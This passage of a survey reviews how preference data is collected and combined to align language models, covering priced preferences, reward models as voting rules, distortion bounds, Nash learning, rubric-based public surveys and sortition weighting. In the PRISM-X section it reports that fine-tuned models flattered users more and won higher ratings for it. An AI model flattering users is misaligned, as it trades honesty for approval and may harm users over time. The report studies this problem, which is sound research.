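A more basic problem with real payments is that labelers have to read both responses before pricing the difference, and then have no reason to buy the better one. Most of the prompts also came from strangers, and a labeler who doesn't need to know about data structures would rationally pay nothing for a better explanation of them, however bad the other response was. The prices in CardinalPrefs are therefore better understood as ratings of importance, expressed in dollars, than as predictions of what anyone would spend. Such ratings can still be useful, but studies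 of hypothetical bias can't show how accurate they are, because there is no real price to compare them with.

The researchers also tried a scale that didn't use dollars. They set the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asked labelers to value others relative to it. The dataset includes both kinds of answer.

The labelers earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for matching one another's answers. The bonuses discourage careless work but also give labelers a reason to guess what others would say. A labeler who cares unusually strongly about medical accuracy would earn more by hiding that preference.

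The assumption that utility is linear in money is reasonable for small amounts, but less so for the dangerous mistakes that motivate the method. Someone might pay $2 to fix a confusing sentence and everything they can spare, say $200, to avoid being poisoned by bad advice. Under the linear assumption, the second improvement is 100 times as important, but that ratio reflects the person's savings as much as their preferences. Stated prices can have the opposite problem, because a labeler can enter a million dollars whether or not they have it. The labelers also didn't have to lower one price to afford another. At an average of $2, the 5,000 or so prices from each labeler would have added up to about $10,000.

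Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's prices by their standard deviation to make prices comparable across labelers. Suppose one labeler prices three improvements at $1, $2 and $9, and another prices them at $10, $20 and $90. After rescaling, their prices are identical. This helps if the second labeler is just more generous with hypothetical money, but it also removes any real difference in how much the two people care. The labelers also priced different pairs, so someone who happened to see more serious mistakes would have their prices shrunk for that reason alone.

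This rescaling is valid only for a single set of preferences. Multiplying all of one person's values by ten doesn't change which model that person likes best, but it can change which model has the highest total across several people. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by assuming that only the developer's preferences need to be satisfied. But they asked each labeler what he or she would personally spend, not what the developer would. If the aim is to follow the developer's priorities, a written guide to how much each kind of mistake matters might work better than five people's personal prices.

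### Bids for whole models

Asking people to price a model avoids the problem of selling a response they have already read, because they can still benefit from using the model later. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PRISM-X* with 530 people who had contributed to the original PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant talked with four models at once about four topics, without knowing which model was which. They then ranked and rated the models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from $0 to $10.

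One of the four models was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Two others were versions of it fine-tuned on the PRISM ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and the other with an adjustment for each participant. The fourth used written information about the participant instead of fine-tuning. The table compares the other three with the unmodified Llama model on a 100-point rating scale and in dollars per week.

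| Model | Difference in rating | Difference in price |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with an adjustment for each person | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Given written information about the person | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The researchers explained the random-draw procedure and tested whether people understood it, but they never sold any subscriptions. The average bid was $2.96, and 18.2% of bids were zero.

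Bids and ratings agreed on the best model 72.3% of the time, about as often as people's ratings agreed with their own rankings. Differences between models in average bid were also nearly proportional to differences in average rating, at six to eight cents per rating point. So in this experiment, bids added little to what the ratings showed about the average person. They might add more where the stakes vary widely, as between a spelling mistake and dangerous advice, but the experiment compared four general-purpose chatbots and didn't test that.

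Prices also don't correct for qualities that people enjoy but might be better off without. The fine-tuned models, which received higher bids, also flattered participants more, according to a language model that scored the conversations. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more flattery, even when responses were equally long. Kirk and colleagues warn that this could harm users over time.

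Bids and ratings were less closely related in a smaller study, *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), which asked 117 Americans to rate responses from four leading models and then bid up to $15 for access to their favourite. Bids were 52 cents higher for each additional point in a response's rated aesthetic quality, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Karim interprets this as evidence that people won't pay for better style. But 52 cents is 8% of the average bid of $6.70, and bids varied so much that the study was probably too small to detect an effect of that size. These bids were hypothetical too, since Karim explained the random draw but didn't carry it out.

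If prices mostly give the same information as ratings, developers may be able to measure preference strength more simply by asking labelers whether a response is slightly better or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a method for training on such answers. The method assumes a labeler says "much better" when the difference they perceive passes a threshold, and it estimates the thresholds along with the scores. Its predictions were within one level of the labeler's answer about 85% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with only a few levels. Whitfill and Slocum object to rating scales because the steps may not be equal in size. Estimating the thresholds partly addresses this objection, but the estimates, like those in the Bradley-Terry model, depend on an assumption about how much people waver.

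People can bid real money for a good response when it is worth money to them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents if they succeeded. They paid out of a fixed sum the researchers had given them, so an unwise bid could cost them money. A bid of 25 cents makes sense for someone who thinks they have at least an even chance of succeeding with the tool. These bids measure how useful people expect the tool to be, and a developer could check them against how often people succeed.

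Honest bids can still be badly informed. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows that the random-draw procedure can fail to reveal what people would pay if they knew the facts, because learning the facts takes effort. A labeler who doesn't notice that a medical answer is wrong will honestly bid nothing to have it corrected, so a developer would need an expert to point out the mistake before asking the labeler for a price.

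## What a single reward model does with disagreement

A developer has to combine answers from people who disagree, whether those answers are comparisons, ratings or prices. Most developers never explicitly choose a rule for this. They pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, which amounts to using a particular voting rule.

### Fitting a reward model as a vote

The rule is the Borda count, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to another response drawn at random:

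$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by this score. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn responses to one prompt, and the reward model can give each response any score. When the loss is at its minimum, a small change to $r(y)$ can't reduce it. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

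$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

The left side is the Borda score, and the right side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for a response with reward $r(y)$. The predicted win rate always rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward. Zermelo's 1929 paper on chess contained this equation.

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a short story. Response A is blunt criticism, B mixes criticism with encouragement, and C is pure praise. As in the running example, 60 of 100 people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and 40 prefer B to A by 3. The 60 rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. The scores in the table come from minimising the logistic loss, with A's score set to zero.

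| Response | Head-to-head results | Average win rate | Fitted score | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 | 2 |
| B (mixed) | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 | 1 |
| C (praise) | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first and predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A to B. A single score per response can't reproduce all three head-to-head results, so the fit matches each response's average win rate and gets individual pairs wrong.

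B also has the higher total utility here, but the comparisons contain no information about utility. B wins because the forty put C between B and A, which lowers A's average win rate. The Borda count in effect treats the number of responses someone ranks between two others as a measure of how strongly they prefer one to the other. If the forty had ranked C last, A would have averaged 80% and B 70%, even if the forty cared just as much about avoiding A.

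Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a reward model to these labels gives a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A wins two, so this apparent data-cleaning step changes the winner to A.

The better rule depends on what the developer wants. The Borda count tends to favour compromises that few people strongly object to. Its critics say this rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Copeland's rule uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win.

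### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score also depends on which other responses are in the comparison. Suppose the language model that generates the responses happens to write four versions of A, the blunt response, that differ only in wording. People still prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and split evenly between the versions of A. Each version of A now has an average win rate of 54%, and B's falls from 70% to 52%. The blunt response now ranks first because the model wrote more versions of it, although nobody's preferences have changed.

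This could easily happen, because language models often give the same answer in many wordings. A developer can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to identify. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives a response less weight when many others are similar to it. If the four versions of A share the weight of one response, B comes first again. The developer still needs a measure of similarity and has to decide whether, for instance, a polite refusal and a curt one count as the same answer.

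Arena ranks language models with the same Bradley-Terry fit. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang warn that this kind of ranking can depend heavily on which pairs of models visitors see. Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which could affect its ranking.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

When every response can have its own score and everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda count at least gives the preferred response the higher score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that responses share, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can reverse a preference that everyone holds.

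They consider reward models that add up weighted features, as in conjoint analysis. The table adapts their construction to two features, length and warmth, both measured relative to the first short response. Sixty people value a response at its length plus four times its warmth. Forty want short responses and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Length | Warmth | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Fitted score |
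|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, first | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| Long, second | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| Medium, first | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Medium, second | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Short, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, second | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All 100 people prefer the second short response to the first. It is slightly shorter, which the forty like, and slightly warmer, which matters more to the sixty than the lost length. But the reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons gives length a weight of about 0.22 and warmth about 0.09, so it scores the second response lower.

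The reversal happens because the two short responses are so similar that comparing them hardly affects the weights. The weights depend mostly on the other comparisons, where 60% of people prefer long responses to medium ones and 60% prefer medium to short. Length increases by the same amount from short to medium as from medium to long, but warmth increases only from short to medium. Length therefore explains the choices well, and warmth seems to add little. The sixty care about warmth far more than this small effect implies, but they would pick the medium response over the short one however much they cared about it.

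Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with a broad class of convex loss functions, even when everyone provides a complete ranking. Fitting the model to majority labels doesn't solve the problem, because any rule for these reward models that uses only the direction of each majority can also rank a response below one that everyone likes less. They propose a version of Copeland's rule that considers only rankings that the reward model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the response that beats the most others by majority, among those that such a ranking can put first, then fills each lower place the same way.

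These proofs show that failures can happen, but nobody seems to know how often they happen in deployed models. Real labelers are rarely unanimous. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, though Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that the problem extends to more flexible reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than Bradley-Terry fitting on synthetic and real data. Running it efficiently on large sets of responses remains an open problem.

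In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) try to approximate Copeland's rule by changing the loss function. Their loss levels off once one response is clearly ahead, so a larger lead barely lowers it further. They prove that it ranks the majority's choice first when fitted to a single pair, but the ordinary logistic loss does that too. Copeland's rule and the rule the logistic loss follows differ only when there are at least three responses, and the evidence that the new loss approximates Copeland's rule in those cases comes mainly from synthetic experiments.

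### Identical win rates, different welfare

Even unlimited comparisons may not show which response gives people more total utility. Suppose 80 people prefer A to B by 0.49 units, 20 prefer B to A by 4 units, and everyone chooses with Bradley-Terry noise. The 80 pick A 62% of the time and the 20 pick it 2% of the time, so A wins about half of the comparisons. But B gives more total utility, because choosing it over A gains the 20 people 80 units in total and loses the other 80 people about 39.

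If we swap A and B in this example, the comparisons still split evenly, but A is now the better response. They would also split evenly if everyone were indifferent. A developer who collects one answer per person can't distinguish these three populations, however many people take part.

Strong preferences count for less than they should because the logistic curve, which converts the strength of a preference into the chance of picking a response, flattens at its ends. A preference of 4 units is about eight times as strong as one of 0.49, but it moves that chance only about four times as far from 50%.

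Gölz and colleagues measure how much utility people can lose this way. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility a developer could achieve by knowing everyone's utilities and the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average utility they might have had. The researchers assume that each utility lies between 0 and 1 and that a person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x)-u(y)))$. A larger $\eta$ means people choose the option with higher utility more consistently.

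When each person answers one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

if there are many possible responses. Nash learning, an alternative to reward models, achieves exactly this bound. Reward learning does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, or twice the minimum. DPO has the same distortion as reward learning in this analysis.

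| $\eta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, because wavering is the only sign of preference strength in this data.

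The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. With $\eta=5$, suppose about 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The special response has an average utility of 0.025, about 2.5 times the 0.010 average of the others, but nobody could identify it from the comparisons. Most people hardly care about any of the responses, and the loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distortion bounds are therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how much utility a real model loses.

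Limiting how far the policy can move from the starting model makes the worst case for reward learning much worse, with distortion that can grow exponentially in $\eta$. Suppose labelers mostly compare A and B with a popular response C, and rarely with each other. The reward model fits the comparisons with C well but is less accurate on A against B. If the starting model almost never writes C, training can't make C common enough to matter, so the result depends on how the reward model scores A against B, where it is least accurate. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this setting.

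The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the ones the starting model writes. The two roughly match when a developer collects comparisons of the starting model's own responses, and it isn't known whether reward learning can perform this badly when they match. Reusing an older dataset or another model's responses would make a mismatch more likely.

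### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every person's ranking is consistent. Suppose 40 people rank three responses A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Whichever response a developer picks, a majority prefers another one.

A reward model can't represent a cycle, because its scores always put the responses in order. Here the average win rates are 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C, so the model scores B highest, although nearly two thirds of people prefer A to B.

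A maximal lottery gives each response a probability instead of choosing a single winner. It sets the probabilities so that no response or mixture of responses would beat the lottery on average. In this example they are 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. Against B, for instance, the lottery picks A, which leads by 30 points, 50% of the time and C, which trails by 50 points, 30% of the time, so the gain and loss cancel out. When one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

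Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, without giving either a score of its own. The policy then plays a game in which its payoff is the chance that people prefer its response to an opponent's. Training looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

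In practice the opponents are versions of the policy itself, and training only approaches the solution. Like RLHF, the method penalizes KL divergence from the starting model.

Exact copies of a response don't affect how often a maximal lottery picks that answer, but near-duplicates can. Nash learning can also do worse than reward learning, despite its strong worst-case guarantee. In the story example, the blunt response beats both others, so Nash learning would always choose it. The reward model chooses the mixed response, which has twice the total gain in utility. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because each of the 100 people always makes the same choice between the same two responses.

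### What a second question reveals

Developers could learn more by asking each person more than one question and recording who gave each answer. Suppose half of labelers prefer a blunt response to a gentle one, and half prefer a long response to a short one. The same people might hold both preferences, or the preferences might be unrelated. To tell these cases apart, developers need to ask the same people both questions.

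A developer who cares about how utility is distributed needs to know how much utilities vary across people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, so their utilitarian welfare is equal, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving some people badly off would choose the first.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove what each kind of question can reveal when people value responses by adding up weighted features. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to find how much utilities vary across people. Two comparisons per person, or one that people answer only if their preference is strong, are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The result for strong preferences supports asking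 labelers whether a response is "much better".

The first of these results seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues, who prove that one comparison per person can't reliably identify the best response. The results differ because the 2026 paper assumes that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, although people can care about different features. If the forty in the running example care three times as much about A and B as the sixty do, the sixty must care more about something else. The paper also assumes that the developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features, which would be difficult with real text.

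Asking people to choose from three options can reveal differences that pairwise comparisons miss. For example, commuters might choose between a car, a red bus and a blue bus. If half strongly prefer the car to either bus and half strongly prefer either bus to the car, every pairwise comparison splits evenly. Every comparison also splits evenly if all commuters are indifferent among the three. When they choose from all three, about half drive in the first population but only a third in the second. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices can recover essentially everything about a population's preferences.

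Collecting several comparisons from each person isn't enough if training ignores which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to both reward learning and Nash learning in this case, because both methods use only the pooled win rates. If a dataset doesn't record which labeler gave each answer, developers can't later switch to a better method that uses this information.

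### An experiment on keeping disagreement

Most of these results are theorems about idealised populations. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues instead ran an experiment to test what happens when developers handle disagreement in different ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender. The ratings covered five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each of 1,761 responses, and they gave different ratings in about 85% of cases.

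The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven open-weight models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change from the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response, rounded | −0.229 |
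| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. In a separate test that kept every rating, the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a binary scale by 0.198. The reduction with the five-point scale was about 22% larger than with the binary one.

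Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging, which reduces the ratings of each response to a single number, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The larger gap is between methods that keep the degree of toxicity and methods that discard either the degree or some of the data. Requiring full agreement removed most of the responses, which probably explains its poor result. Majority voting may have lost data too, since three raters choosing among five answers will often have no majority.

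The comparison of scales has a similar problem. The researchers created the binary ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so the binary version also had less data. People might have answered differently if they had seen only two options. The extended version of the paper (2025) acknowledges this and recommends collecting ratings separately on each scale.

The result may not apply to the models most people use. All seven models were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and lacked the usual safety training, so they had plenty of toxicity to remove. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on only 50 responses, with 85% agreement. Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily satisfy more people. Every version of the training still produced a single model for everyone, and the researchers didn't ask the people who had disagreed whether they preferred the result.

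### One compromise or several rewards

A developer can also avoid combining preferences by giving different people different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) illustrates the potential gain with two equally common types of user. One type gets a utility of 1 from the first response and 0 from the second, and the other gets the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred response yields 1.

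Their method learns one policy that adapts to groups of users, using a single comparison per person. A developer chooses the groups in advance, and a user can belong to several. For each group, the method matches the best guarantee that Nash learning gives for the population as a whole. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with simulated comparisons for training and separate ratings to measure utility. The group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The results are encouraging, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing responses to any possible prompt.

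The gain depends on whether group membership predicts what people want. If it doesn't, Brodkey and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a policy that treats everyone the same. In Ali and colleagues' data, demographic groups seem to be only a rough guide to those preferences. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a small but consistent difference. But agreement within the groups compared was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

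Developers can instead group people by their answers and train a reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that skips the grouping and fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's win rates. A system could then show several responses, let users choose which reward model to follow, or pick a reward model at random each time. To personalize rewards fully, a developer can describe each user as a mixture of a few shared reward models, which takes only a handful of answers to estimate.

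So far, the measured benefits of personalisation are smaller than the theory allows. In the PRISM-X experiment, fine-tuning on everyone's pooled ratings achieved about three quarters of the improvement that came from also adjusting for each person. Personal rewards may also reinforce what people already believe, since someone who enjoys agreement will get more of it. A shared model is easier to inspect, and its broad appeal is an advantage when a developer knows little about who will use it.

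Personalisation also can't settle disagreements about decisions that affect other people. If an AI system helps allocate kidneys, two people with different priorities can't each have their own allocation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each person's preferences separately and then combining them by an explicit rule. For example, a developer could maximise total utility while limiting how much any person or group loses.

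In the running example, always choosing B gives the highest total utility. Compared with tossing a coin between A and B, it takes 0.5 units from each of the sixty and gives 1.5 to each of the forty, for a net gain of 30. If nobody may lose more than 0.25 units, the system can choose B at most 75% of the time, and the net gain falls to 15. The developer has to decide whether protecting the sixty is worth giving up those 15 units.

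## Public surveys about how models should behave

A developer who limits how much any group can lose still has to choose the limit, and more comparison data won't settle that choice. Some developers have surveyed the public for help with decisions like this, asking either for general principles or for opinions on responses to particular prompts.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed survey so far, which produced *CoVal*, a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026. Participants ranked responses, then described what a good response should do and avoid. The researchers turned these descriptions into rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading a response.

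### Asking people for their reasons

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 synthetic prompts on subjects where people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The researchers based the prompts on parts that people could reasonably disagree about in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. These parts included principles on being empathetic, expressing uncertainty and presenting different political opinions.

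For each prompt, a language model came up with several views of the ideal answer and wrote responses to match. Participants ranked four of these responses. They then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate criteria of their own, which nobody else saw or rated.

Language models removed unusable criteria, such as "+1" or instructions that contradicted themselves, which left 986 prompts with an average of about 15 criteria each. The researchers released two versions of the data. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four criteria per prompt. A language model merged similar criteria and selected the highest-rated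 ones that didn't conflict, and people reviewed the results.

### One rubric and its score

In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The table gives a shortened core rubric and the scores of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 Chat answers immediately, and GPT-5 Thinking reasons before answering.

| Criterion | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
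| Encourage the parent to express unconditional love | 0 | 1 |
| Keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions | 1 | 1 |
| Affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones | 1 | 1 |
| Give at least three conversation starters and a short script | 0 | 1 |

A response's core score is the share of criteria it meets, so GPT-5 Chat gets 50% and GPT-5 Thinking gets 100%. The full version weights each criterion by its average rating $\bar r_i$ and the number of people who rated it, $n_i$:

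$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{criteria met by } y}\bar r_i\, n_i^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

The fourth root gives extra raters only a little extra influence. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of $5\times 2=10$, the same as a criterion that only its author rated, at 10. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six criteria, about nine of the 15 came from one person each, and those nine could easily dominate the score. Participants could also rate everything at 10 without giving anything up, which vote budgets are meant to prevent.

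### How well rubrics predict rankings

To test the rubrics, the researchers had 685 of the original participants and 297 others rank new sets of three responses to 140 of the prompts. Each set contained the original participants' favourite, one response that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the rubric's criteria, and one it had rewritten to be clearer and more helpful in general.

The response with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The result was about the same for people who had no part in writing the rubrics. When the researchers first averaged everyone's rankings for a prompt, the full rubrics, with 15 criteria, predicted the order of 75% of pairs, and the core rubrics, with only four, did as well at 76%. Averaging removes much of the variation between people, which makes the order easier to predict.

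The rubrics did worse on the original four responses, where the full rubrics matched the average ranking on 61% of pairs and the core rubrics on 58%. This is surprising because the people who ranked these responses had also written the criteria, and because the responses differed more in their rubric scores, which usually made the winner easier to predict.

This is probably because the original responses expressed different points of view, while the later ones were all versions of one popular response. If so, the rubrics are better at identifying improvements that most people like than at predicting which side of a dispute people will take. The later test may also have been easier because a model had written one response to satisfy the rubric. The published figures combine all three pairs, so they don't show how often people preferred that response to the general rewrite.

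Hitzig and colleagues used the rubrics to compare five models from the GPT-5 family. All scored well above 50%, and the models that reason before answering scored higher than the chat models. An internal version of GPT-5 that more often complies with harmful requests scored lowest. The criteria help explain these differences. For example, when a user asked how to adopt a Guatemalan child using forged documents and bribery, both GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5 Thinking refused, but GPT-5 Thinking scored higher because it was clearer about the criminal penalties and directed the user to legal experts in Guatemala.

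The researchers recommend using the scores mainly for diagnosis. A model trained to maximise them might write long responses that touch on every criterion without handling any of them well.

### What a bare pick leaves out

If people had only picked GPT-5 Thinking's response to the parent, a developer could attribute the choice to the response's length, confidence or sample scripts. The rubric narrows the possible explanations but doesn't prove that its criteria caused the choice. PRISM participants showed that people can rate a quality as important without favouring responses that have more of it.

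Asking people to pick one response also hides cases where they would accept more than one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines feedback from Malaysian participants on which responses were acceptable. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. In a dataset that kept only the winner, the second response would count as a failure. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more responses tied for most accepted, though such ties are to be expected if only three people judged each prompt.

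### The survey on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an earlier analysis that used the same participants and prompts to check whether people agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, so the two publications aren't independent evidence. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

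OpenAI gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same responses that participants, who never read the document, had ranked. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't show how much people agreed with the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 Thinking on data about human preferences, so the model might have ranked the responses much as people did without reading the document. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings. Repeating the ranking without the Model Spec would show how much difference it made, but OpenAI reports no such test.

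OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Model Spec in two ways. A reasoning model studied the disagreements, suggested edits, and kept those that brought the automated rankings closer to people's. A researcher also read the responses and participants' explanations and suggested edits. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

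OpenAI adopted some of the proposals and rejected or postponed others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives examples. One change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to specific audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because it considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

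There are reasonable arguments against simply following the majority here. Participants judged each response separately, without considering, for instance, what would happen if a campaign sent tailored messages to millions of people. But OpenAI didn't show participants its proposed edits, so it doesn't know whether the people who prompted a change would have approved of the wording.

### Voting on principles

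An earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, let members of the public write the principles themselves. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a model should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Anthropic then used its Constitutional AI method to train a model on the resulting principles.

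*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) reports that the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is fewer than 40 votes per person, so a typical participant voted on only a small share of the statements. The final document had 75 clauses.

Polis let participants raise subjects that the organisers hadn't thought of, while OpenAI selected the subjects for its survey. But OpenAI's participants saw concrete responses, and Polis participants voted on general rules without seeing how a model would apply them.

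### Making the respondents match a population

The Polis participants were broadly representative of American adults in age, gender, income and geography. By contrast, many preference datasets come from whoever signs up for online work. Sana and colleagues tried to correct for this with sortition, choosing people by lottery as citizens' assemblies do.

The researchers started with 1,394 PRISM participants and set quotas to match American adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people. Many panels of that size would qualify, so an algorithm set the odds of drawing each one. It made the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

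The researchers used this lottery in two ways. For the first, they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. For the second, they kept everyone's comparisons and weighted each person by their chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the average DPO loss on person $i$'s comparisons and $k$ is the size of the panel. Suppose a pool has 80 younger people and 20 older people, and a panel of ten needs five of each. A younger person has a 1 in 16 chance of being selected and an older person has a 1 in 4 chance, so each older person gets four times as much weight as each younger person.

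To evaluate the models, GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 clauses from Collective Constitutional AI. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times by how well they followed the clauses. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
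| One panel chosen by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the unweighted model, the panel's model won 61.8% of the time and the weighted model won 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same with two smaller Llama models.

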